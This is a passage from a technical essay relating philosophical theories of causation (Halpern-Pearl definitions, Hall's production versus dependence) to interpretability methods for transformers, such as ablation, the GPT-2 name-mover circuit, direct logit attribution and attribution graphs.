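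Condition 2(a) is the ordinary counterfactual test, applied in a situation that may differ from the actual one. For example, if Billy hadn't thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw. Condition 2(a) alone is too permissive, because the shattering would also have depended on Billy's throw if Suzy hadn't thrown. Condition 2(b) excludes Billy's throw as a cause. His rock never hit the bottle, so the actual value of "Billy's rock hits" is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

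*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies this by allowing the variables in $W$ to be held only at their actual values, so condition 2(b) holds automatically. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with "Billy's rock hits" held at 0, the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. Halpern made this change because it matches how people argue that Suzy's throw was the cause, by pointing out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's didn't.

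Applied to the four networks, with "Y is at least 1" as the effect, the two definitions give these causes:

| Network | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Single carrier | A | A |
| Symmetric overdetermination | A; B | A and B together, each only "part of a cause" |
| Preemption | A | A |
| Double prevention | A; C; E's being off | A; C; E's being off |

The definitions disagree only about the symmetric network. The 2005 definition lets one set B to 0 and then check whether A matters, which in a laboratory means removing A from a network that has already lost B. Halpern and Pearl allow this because freezing variables at their actual values would miss some causes. Under the 2015 definition, A and B count as one joint cause because changing Y requires changing both. Halpern considers this an advantage because it distinguishes a fire that needed only one of two sparks from a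 fire that needed both.

Both definitions extend dependence to cases that the simple theory misses, but neither captures production. They count A in the preemption network and C in the double prevention network simply as causes, although in Hall's terms A is a cause only by production and C only by dependence.

These definitions also take a lot of computation to apply. A variable counts as a cause if *some* choice of frozen variables reveals its influence, but other choices can hide that influence, as freezing E hides C's. Halpern proves that checking a single candidate under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads by freezing every possible set of the other heads would take about $10^{43}$ runs.

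### What counts as "off"

Hall objects in *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) that two situations can share the same equations and still differ in what causes what. In an example of this kind that Halpern discusses, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison Victim's coffee. Bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, so the equation is the same as in the symmetric network. But few people would say that the antidote saved Victim, whereas most would say that Suzy's rock helped break the bottle if it landed at the same time as Billy's.

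Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of Victim's survival. Under the 2015 definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that causation involves more than structural equations, and added a theory of what is normal. Coffee normally contains no poison, so one shouldn't judge the antidote by imagining that the coffee is poisoned.

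A neural network raises the same difficulty, because its components have no obvious normal state. Suppose B in the symmetric network outputs 1 on every prompt. Its 1 then resembles the absence of poison more than a thrown rock. If researchers replace A and B with zeros, Y falls to 0. If they replace each with its average over other prompts, B stays at 1 and so does Y. The choice of replacement value therefore helps determine what counts as a cause, as normality does in Halpern's theory.

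Whether a part counts as a cause can depend on the replacement value. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Jane isn't part of a cause of his death, because without Julie's dose he would have lived. But if the least Julie could have given was half a dose, Jane becomes part of a cause, because Bob then survives only if both women give less. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done, and prefers to say that Jane contributed in both cases.

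Suppose, similarly, that the right token wins only if two heads together write at least 1, and that they write 0.5 and 1. Replacing the stronger head's output with zero is enough to make the token lose, so the weaker head seems irrelevant. If researchers instead replace the stronger head's output with its average over other prompts, and that average is 0.5, the total is still 1, and the token loses only when they replace both heads' outputs. The weaker head now seems relevant, although what it writes on this prompt hasn't changed.

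Freezing a part can also give a misleading result. In another of Halpern's examples, the assassin does add poison, but only because Bodyguard has added the antidote. As a network, this is $T = A$ and $Y = 1 - T(1 - A)$, where A is the antidote, T is the poison and Y is Victim's survival. Removing A also removes T, so Y stays at 1. Removing A with T frozen at 1 brings Y down to 0. A gives the same results in the preemption network, but here it has only protected Y from a threat that A itself created. All versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly count A as a cause of Y unless one adds considerations of normality. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by removing both parts, which brings Y down to 0 in the preemption network but leaves it at 1 here.

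### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that such problems bias interpretability research in a predictable direction. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, whose activation levels off once either is active. Removing just one then changes little, so a search that tests neurons one at a time will discard both. Mueller gives the example of a component that predicts country names and receives input from a detector of geographical terms and a detector of political terms. The two detectors may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, although they respond to different things.

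As evidence that redundancy is common, Mueller points out that developers can prune language models, or train smaller models to imitate them, without much loss of performance. This shows that the models have more parts than they need, but not that two parts were each sufficient for the same answer on the same prompt. Mueller acknowledges that causes in a network often add up, in which case removing any one of them has a visible effect.

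Mueller proposes three remedies. Researchers can't test every combination of components, but they can build sets greedily, adding one component at a time. They can use more varied prompts, because components that looked alike may behave differently on them. They can also inject high activations into inactive components, as well as ablating active ones.

For preemption, Mueller says that simple ablation would discover the preempting cause but not its backup. In the preemption network it discovers neither, because removing A leaves Y at 1. The claim holds only if the backup compensates partly. Let the backup make up a fraction $s$ of what A wrote, so that $B = s(1 - A)$. Removing A then changes the output by

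$$\Delta Y = -(1 - s).$$

If researchers ignore changes smaller than 0.2, they will find A when the backup restores less than 80% of the loss and miss it when the backup restores more. In Mueller's version of the story, stopping Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle, which corresponds to $s = 1$. Researchers could still detect an effect of removing A in that case if they recorded B as well as Y, because B rises from 0 to 1.

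Mueller's other argument is that dependence is not transitive. In an example credited to Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it.

Mueller takes from Halpern two conditions that together guarantee transitivity. The earlier cause must be able to bring about every value of the intermediate one, and every path from the earlier cause to the effect must run through the intermediate one. A single head or neuron rarely meets these conditions, because many others influence the same targets and many routes go around it. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer comes closer, since everything has to pass through it, but it is too large to interpret as one part.

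Mueller uses Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, to illustrate what this can hide. Given a numbered list that has reached 3, the model predicts "4". Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a circuit of "features", patterns of activation that a second network had learned to detect and that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. One feature in a layer-3 attention block promoted the next item in a sequence, but it had no incoming connections in the circuit, so it was unclear what activated it.

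Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the effect instead of the model's prediction. This revealed a chain of earlier features. Features in layer 0 responded to particular numbers, features in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 to increasing sequences. A parallel chain responded to commas, then to commas in lists of numbers. None of these features were in the original circuit.

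The example shows that a search for effects on the output can miss how the network builds an important intermediate part. It is weaker evidence that dependence failed to carry through the chain, as in the hiker case. The early features may have had a small effect on the prediction that nothing cancelled but that fell below the cut-off for inclusion. Mueller also notes a drawback of looking for local effects, since the new circuit included features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the particular texts used and have little to do with counting.

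Hall's distinction makes the failure of transitivity less surprising, because he treats transitivity as a property of production, not dependence. The boulder creates a threat and the ducking removes it, so neither helps produce the hiker's survival. In Pythia, number detectors seem to feed sequence detectors, which feed the feature that promotes "4". If each step is production, the number detectors helped produce the "4", even if removing them would change the output little or not at all. This is also an inference, and it requires an account of what production in a network would be.

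### What could production mean in a transformer?

Two of Hall's theses help to judge possible answers. Locality requires an unbroken series of intermediate causes between a cause and its effect, and Intrinsicness requires that an exact copy of a producing structure produce the same effect, whatever surrounds it.

Locality is almost too easy to satisfy in a network if it requires only a path of arrows from cause to effect. C has such a path to Y, through E. In Hall's story, nothing travels from Billy's shot to Suzy's plane, but a network's connections always carry some number, even if it is 0. To exclude C, we have to treat E's 0 as an absence, which again requires deciding which value of a component counts as "off".

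One candidate for production is writing to the residual stream. On this view, a component produces the answer if it adds a vector that favours the right token and that vector reaches the output. Locality holds because the vector is present in the stream at every layer between the component and the output, unless something cancels it. C doesn't produce the answer in this sense because it writes nothing to Y.

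Intrinsicness holds less well, because the final rescaling depends on the whole stream. The same vector can raise the right token's score by more in one context than in another. But the rescaling never reverses the sign of the vector's effect, so it doesn't change which of two tokens the vector favours. Intrinsicness holds even less well for a vector that reaches the output through an MLP, because the MLP's response also depends on the whole stream.

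In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this visible by splitting each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 terms that add up exactly to the layer's output. They wanted to trace whole paths through the network, partly in response to Mueller's arguments about preemption and transitivity. Most of the terms belong to a single head, to the MLP, or to a head's output passed through the MLP. Two are "compensation" terms, which contain the part of the MLP's response to several inputs together that it would not produce for each separately.

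Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ is the sum of its inputs, and two heads send it 2 and −1. Separately, the heads would produce outputs of 2 and 0, but together they produce 1, which is 1 less than the sum of the separate outputs. This difference can't be attributed to either head alone, so a complete account of what each component wrote still leaves part of the result without an individual producer.

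A narrower candidate for production is copying by attention. A head at the end of the sentence produces "Mary" if it attends to that name and copies it forward. The copy moves between distant words in one step, so Locality holds along the network's arrows but not along the text. Components that affect only where a head attends help select the name but don't supply it, so on this account the answer can depend on them even though they don't produce it.

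But how much a head copies from one position depends on all the others, because softmax makes its attention weights sum to 1. If "Mary" scores 2 and the only other word scores 0, "Mary" gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third word that scores 2 cuts that to 47%, although nothing about "Mary" or its match with the head has changed. Counting all the competing words as part of the producing structure would preserve Intrinsicness, but then almost every earlier word in the text would help to produce the answer.

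Mueller suggests a third possibility, based on the theory that causes transfer a conserved quantity. In networks that process text one step at a time and carry a state forward, the quantity might be related to that state. Mueller leaves open what it would be in a transformer. The residual stream is a poor match, because components add to it without losing anything. When a head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, the original stays where it was. The stream is exactly the sum of everything written to it, but that sum isn't fixed. If someone found a conserved quantity, production would probably satisfy both of Hall's theses, since the quantity would pass directly between components and belong to the process itself.

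Writing to the residual stream is the easiest of the three to measure and comes closest to Hall's concept of production, provided one also checks what happens to the vector later.

### Which token wins, or by how much

Each of these verdicts depends on which effect researchers choose. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, April rain keeps a forest from burning in May, and the forest burns in June instead. Under their definition, the rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire. They also extend the definition to contrasts, so one can say that the rain caused a fire in June rather than in May.

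The effect in a language model might be a preference for "Mary" over "John", or it might be the margin between the two names' logits. If removing a head lowers GPT-2 small's average margin from 3.56 to 2.56, the model still prefers "Mary" by about 13 to 1, so the head makes a difference to the margin but not to which name the model prefers.

In an example Halpern uses for legal responsibility, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, and the fish die. Whether each company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them. If it takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the 2015 definition, and if it takes 50, neither is a cause alone but the two together are. For a version with logits, suppose one head favours "Mary" by 1.0, another favours her by 0.6, and the rest of the network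 favours "John" by a fixed amount.

| Rest of the network favours "John" by | Margin for "Mary" | After removing the 1.0 head | After removing the 0.6 head | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A negative margin means that "John" wins. In the top row, "Mary" needs both heads to win. In the middle row, she needs only the stronger one, and in the bottom row she still wins without either one alone. Removing the stronger head always lowers the margin by 1.0, and removing the weaker one lowers it by 0.6, because the heads do the same thing in every row and only the strength of the opposition changes.

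Almost any component will shift the margin slightly, just as a gust of wind slightly changes how the bottle breaks. Researchers who measure the margin therefore still need a cut-off or a specific contrast, such as why the margin is 3.56 rather than below 2.

Measuring the effect more finely also reveals dependence in symmetric overdetermination, but not in complete preemption. In the symmetric network, removing A or B alone leaves Y unchanged only because Y can't exceed 1. The sum $A + B$, measured before that limit applies, drops from 2 to 1 when either part is removed. In the preemption network, Y is already a plain sum, and it stays at 1 when A is removed.

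## What removing components shows

Ablating a component and letting later components react tests whether the output depends on it. But it is hard to define what removing a component means. Suzy can refrain from throwing, but an attention head always writes some vector to the residual stream, so researchers have to choose a vector to replace its usual output.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

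*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on this prompt. The common kinds of ablation treat the two parts differently.

| Ablation | What the head writes instead | Information destroyed | Counterfactual |
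|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | The head writes nothing |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $\delta(x)$ | The head writes the same thing on every prompt |
| Resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | $\delta(x)$, with information about $x'$ in its place | The head responds to another prompt, $x'$ |

For a head that copies names, $\mu$ might give later components the information that a name comes next, while $\delta(x)$ gives them the information about which name. If zeroing the head lowers the score, the model may have lost either kind of information. Zero is also an arbitrary replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

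In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show that choosing between zeroing and resampling can change whether a component appears to matter. They used a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only for the position of each token. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling this connection changes nothing, whereas zeroing it removes information the head needs. The output depends on the head receiving position information, but not on which prompt that information comes from.

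The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the damage from each across a range of grammatical tests. The correlation is at least 0.988 in most of the models, including Llama and Mistral, but only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activations are almost zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same. In GPT-2, the averages are often far from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero-ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 41%, and mean-ablating them lowered it by about 36%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

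A replacement can also do damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the replacement misleads later components. It may make them treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what other components have written and so cause behaviour that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

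$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big].$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. The constant $a^*$ carries no information about the prompt, so if another replacement does more damage, the excess must come from spoofing. For the median component on the indirect object task, $a^*$ did only 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as means. Much of the damage researchers measure with the usual methods may therefore come from the replacement values rather than from the loss of the component's output.

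Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without information from the component, not what would have happened if the component had been inactive, so it doesn't settle what "off" means. Li and Janson prove that no replacement that is independent of the prompt does less damage on average, so optimal ablation is the method least likely to find that the output depends on a component.

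### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on GPT-2 small, found the results noisy, and used mean ablation instead. They took the means from sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences keep the grammar but have no single right answer. In the original sentences one name always appears twice, so means taken from them would have preserved the information that a name repeats, which helps with the task. They also averaged separately within each template, so that the words at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

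They had already identified the three main name movers by tracing which heads affect the output directly. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, they removed all three at once. The mean logit difference fell by only about 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4. The odds in favour of the right name were still about 29 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 before.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the tracing with the name movers removed. Heads that had contributed slightly to the right answer now contributed most. Eight of these belonged to no other group and had an effect of more than 2%, a cut-off the researchers describe as arbitrary, and they named these eight backup name movers. The negative name movers now wrote less strongly against the right name, and one of them, head 10.7, wrote in favour of it.

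The 5% drop is compatible with at least four causal structures. The name movers might have contributed little. Other heads might already have been writing enough to determine the answer, as in symmetric overdetermination, or might have taken over after the removal, as in preemption. The name movers' output might also cause other heads to write against it. If the name movers write 3 in favour of "Mary" and this causes the negative heads to write 2 against it, removing the name movers lowers the total for "Mary" by only 1, even if nothing replaces them. Tracing the changes in the other heads gives evidence for a mixture of replacement and reduced opposition, but the drop alone does not.

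Wang and colleagues did not establish why the model compensates. They guessed that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might have taught it to cope with missing parts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing heads one at a time identifies the backups poorly with each of four kinds of replacement value, so a better replacement value doesn't make them easy to find.

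### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The surprise about the backups led Wang and colleagues to look for more systematic tests of their circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the mean logit difference that remains after removing everything outside the set in brackets. They proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs about as well as the whole model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
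- Completeness: the circuit and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in $C$.
- Minimality: every head $v$ in the circuit matters in some situation, so there is a set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, meaning it achieved 87% of the model's score. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a gap of only 0.1. By this criterion alone, leaving out the backups improves the explanation.

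Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A proposed circuit that includes only one of them is faithful. But if researchers remove that circuit's heads from the full model, the other circuit still gives the right answer, while removing the same heads from the proposed circuit leaves nothing.

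In the preemption network from the previous section, A alone is a faithful circuit, but so is B alone, because removing A turns B on. A complete circuit has to include both, and B also passes the minimality test, because removing it matters once A is gone. Yet B wrote nothing in the original run. A complete and minimal circuit shows how performance depends on components across many possible removals, but it may contain components that did not help to produce the answer.

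A full test of completeness would cover every subset of the circuit, about 67 million for 26 heads. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets built one head at a time to maximize the gap. The random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps for the full circuit but showed that the simpler one was incomplete. The targeted search found gaps of up to 3.09 in the full circuit, which is 87% of the model's original score, and similarly large gaps in the simpler one. The subsets it found contained heads of several kinds, so it was unclear what the circuit lacked.

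In the minimality test, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference in at least one situation. The change could be an increase. When name movers 9.9 and 10.0 were already gone from the circuit, removing 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

Even the 87% depends on the details of the test. Miller and colleagues found lower scores when they resampled activations instead of using means, and lower scores again when they ablated heads at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Removing connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. In one version the median was well over 100%, which means the circuit outperformed the full model. The score also varied widely between prompts, and the circuit did not match the model on many individual sentences, though it did on average.

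Tests of which components are necessary and which are sufficient can also give sets of different sizes. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) treats each neuron and each attention-head channel as a component in a newly trained model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Removing thirteen of these components changes the prediction at one position, but keeping only eight and zeroing the rest at that position preserves it.

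### Removing MLP layers one at a time and together

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues removed MLP layers instead of heads. Removing the first layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model favoured the wrong name. The model still performed well after they removed any one of the other eleven, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, or odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong name.

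The first layer is also important on another task and under different kinds of ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks it first among GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers for recalling facts, whether researchers replace its output with zeros, a mean or its output on another prompt.

The result for the other eleven layers matches the table's predictions for both symmetric overdetermination and preemption. Several layers might each have been sufficient on its own, or some might have stood in for others. Removing them together can't distinguish between these possibilities.

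Simple addition of the layers' effects could also explain much of the pattern. Removing all eleven layers lowered the logit difference by about 4.7. If each layer contributed equally, removing one would lower it by about 0.4, and the model would still strongly favour the right name. This explanation requires no backups and no layer that was sufficient by itself. Alternatively, the layers may do general processing that the attention heads depend on, and the heads may still work without one layer but not without all eleven.

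Removing two layers, then three, and so on would help distinguish these explanations. The score should decline steadily if the layers' effects add up, but if several layers are each sufficient, it should stay high until the last of them is removed. Wang and colleagues removed either one layer or all eleven and left a closer study of the MLPs to later work.

### States that the network never reaches on its own

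Removing eleven layers at once may also mean that the network no longer works in anything like its normal way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) examines this problem for interventions in general.

Grant and colleagues begin with a geometric example. Suppose a network's natural states are the points on or inside a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Each coordinate is normal, but the combination never occurs naturally. They prove that, for almost any shape the natural region might have, some such swaps produce states outside it. They also found that three common methods of intervention produce unnatural states in practice. None of these methods removes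 heads, but mean ablation similarly combines one component's average with the other components' values on the current prompt.

An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if it does not affect later computation. For instance, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect on them. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim it is used to support. A change that does not affect a layer's output may still alter steps inside the layer, which matters to anyone trying to explain those steps.

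Harmful divergence activates hidden pathways, parts that are silent in natural states but affect behaviour under the intervention. In their worked example, a network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4),$$

which is zero in every natural state. To turn a "B" state into an "A" state, they add the average difference between the two classes. For one of the B states this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit outputs 0.5. The network answers "A", which seems to confirm that the intervention worked, but the answer comes entirely from a unit that plays no part when the network says "A" naturally. An intervention can also look harmless in the contexts researchers test and change the answer in others.

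A hidden pathway seems a lot like Billy, who does nothing unless someone stops Suzy, so the objection applies directly to backup heads. Their response might come from an established reserve, or it might be an accident of the strange state that the removal created. If dropout explains the backups, the objection is weaker, because training would have included similar damage. In either case, the original run contained no intervention, so the backups' response to one isn't evidence that they produced the answer in that run.

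As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalize unnatural states. They average natural states that have the properties the intervention is supposed to create, and call the result $h_{CL}$. When training a method to choose which directions to swap, they add a penalty on the distance between the altered state $\hat{h}$ and this target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h},\, h_{CL}).$$

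A small penalty reduced divergence in a language model with 7 billion parameters without making the interventions less accurate. In a synthetic task, a modified version of the penalty cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

This recommendation is also hard to apply to removal. When researchers swap one name for another, they can look up how the network represents the other name. But there may be no natural state in which GPT-2 reads the sentence about Mary and John while its name movers carry no name. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the network from its natural states and testing the intervention in varied contexts, which are both easier to adopt.

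### What a large drop or a null result establishes

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rank causal claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which rises from correlation to the effects of interventions to what would have happened in a particular case. They place ablation on the middle rung. If replacing head 9.6's output changes the answers on the indirect object task, researchers may conclude only that this intervention has this effect on the prompts they tested, not that the result holds for all similar prompts or that head 9.6 is *the* mechanism, since others may be able to do the same job. In 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

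They also hold, correctly, that an average effect doesn't show that the answer to one particular prompt would have changed. This matters because Miller and colleagues found variation between prompts. But researchers can rerun that particular prompt, as long as they choose a replacement value and, as Joshi and colleagues say, specify what they hold fixed.

Within those limits, a large drop establishes dependence but not production. When Wang and colleagues removed all four S-inhibition heads from their circuit, the logit difference fell to 0.24. The answer depends on these heads, but they work by steering the name movers' attention away from "John". If producing the answer means copying "Mary" forward, they don't produce it. In double prevention, too, removing Billy's shot stops the bombing just as removing Suzy's flight does. A large drop may also come partly from spoofing, in which case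 it overstates how much the model relied on the missing information.

A null result is evidence that the output doesn't depend on the component, at least for the replacement and prompts tested. If the result is an average, individual prompts may still show large effects in opposite directions. A null result establishes almost nothing about production, because removing Suzy's throw also leaves the bottle broken, even though her throw broke it. If removing a larger group of components then causes a drop, the output depends on that group, but the group may include backups that did nothing in the original run.

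The 5% drop therefore shows only that GPT-2 small's average score hardly depended on the name movers. To find out whether they produced "Mary", researchers have to trace the heads' output in the intact model.

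## What tracing a component's contribution shows

Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can measure what the name movers wrote towards "Mary" without altering the network. Following that contribution through later components is harder. The methods that attempt it hold parts of the network fixed or bring in activations from another prompt, and some of them measure dependence instead of production.

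### Reading a component's share of the answer

Direct logit attribution measures how strongly a component's output favours one token over another. Let $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ be the unembedding vectors for the two names, and let $\sigma$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Leaving aside constant terms,

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot x_{\text{final}}}{\sigma} = \sum_c \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot c}{\sigma},$$

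where $c$ runs over the outputs of the embedding, the heads and the MLPs. Each term in the sum is one component's direct logit attribution.

For example, suppose the stream has two numbers, $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ is (5, −5), and the normalisation divides the stream by its length. The embedding writes (1, 1), head A writes (3, 0) and head B writes (0, 2). The final stream is their sum, (4, 3), which has length 5. The embedding's share is 0, A's is 3 and B's is −2, so the logit for "Mary" is 1 higher than the logit for "John".

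Although A's share of the margin is 3, removing A lowers the margin by 4.16, to −3.16. The removal leaves (1, 3), whose length is only about 3.16, so the normalisation magnifies what remains. In a real network, removing A would also change the outputs of later components. The attribution describes what A wrote in the actual run, so it is a more natural measure of production than of dependence.

Wang and colleagues used the same dot product, without the normalisation, to study the name movers. On average these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. The attention they gave a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how strongly they wrote in its direction. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, applied a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only there, and converted the result to logits.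 The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Direct logit attribution misses components that contribute indirectly. The circuit's two duplicate token heads write at the second "John", not at the end of the sentence. Their outputs are not terms in the final sum, so the method assigns them no share, even though the S-inhibition heads rely on information from them.

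A large share can mislead too. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a first-layer head in a four-layer model. When a sentence about a cupboard ends "either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head's attribution favours "bottom" over "top". But when they gave the head unrelated text as input, its attribution hardly changed. The same swap sharply changed the attributions of other high-scoring heads. The first-layer head's output favours "bottom" regardless of its input, and later heads erase most of that output.

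Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head does not directly contribute to these predictions. Its constant output shows only that the head supplies no information about this prompt, because a constant output can still push the model towards "bottom". The erasure is better evidence that the head didn't produce the answer. Direct logit attribution doesn't detect the erasure, because it scores the head and the components that erase its output separately.

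### Following the largest contributions backwards

To trace indirect contributions, one can identify the vectors that made up the final stream, then the vectors that made up those, and so on back to the prompt. Ferrando and Voita (2024) automate this in *Information Flow Routes*. Their algorithm starts from the final stream at the position of the prediction, keeps each incoming contribution whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this for the positions and layers those contributions came from. It needs only one ordinary run of the model.

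If a state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ depends on how close it is to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}.$$

The notation $\lVert y \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of $y$'s entries. To apply the formula to attention, the method splits each head's output by the position it came from and treats the attention weights as constants.

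On the indirect object task, the routes consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, along with several almost always active heads that the original circuit lacked. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names, these general-purpose heads disappeared, which suggests that they help the model read any sentence of this form. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. *The Same But Different* (2024), which studies multilingual models using both kinds of method, similarly notes that information flow routes need no carefully matched pairs of prompts but tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components.

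A route is closer in form to production than to dependence, because it is a connected chain of events in the actual run, and finding it requires no assumption about what would have happened otherwise. However, Mueller objects that similarity, the measure of importance used here, is only a proxy for a component's importance to what comes later, so the routes may not be faithful to the network's causal structure.

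The proxy can fail because a large vector can dominate the stream without affecting the answer. Suppose one component writes (49, 0) and another writes (0, 1), so that the sum is (49, 1). Their importances are 0.98 and 0.02, so the algorithm drops the second component at the threshold of 0.03 that Ferrando and Voita used for the indirect object task. But if later layers read only the second number, the second component is the only one of the two that affects the answer.

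### Attribution graphs

An alternative to measuring similarity is to calculate how much each component contributes to the next. An exact calculation is hard because the effect of one input to an MLP depends on the others. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by building a substitute for the model in which contributions can be added together.

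Researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In an 18-layer model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute match the original exactly, and they freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold above which each feature becomes active.

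An attribution graph connects the active features, the prompt's tokens, the correction terms and the output. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the weights of all routes from $s$ to $t$ that pass through no other feature. These routes run along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that such an edge measures direct influence on one particular input, unlike scores that compare a normal prompt with a corrupted one.

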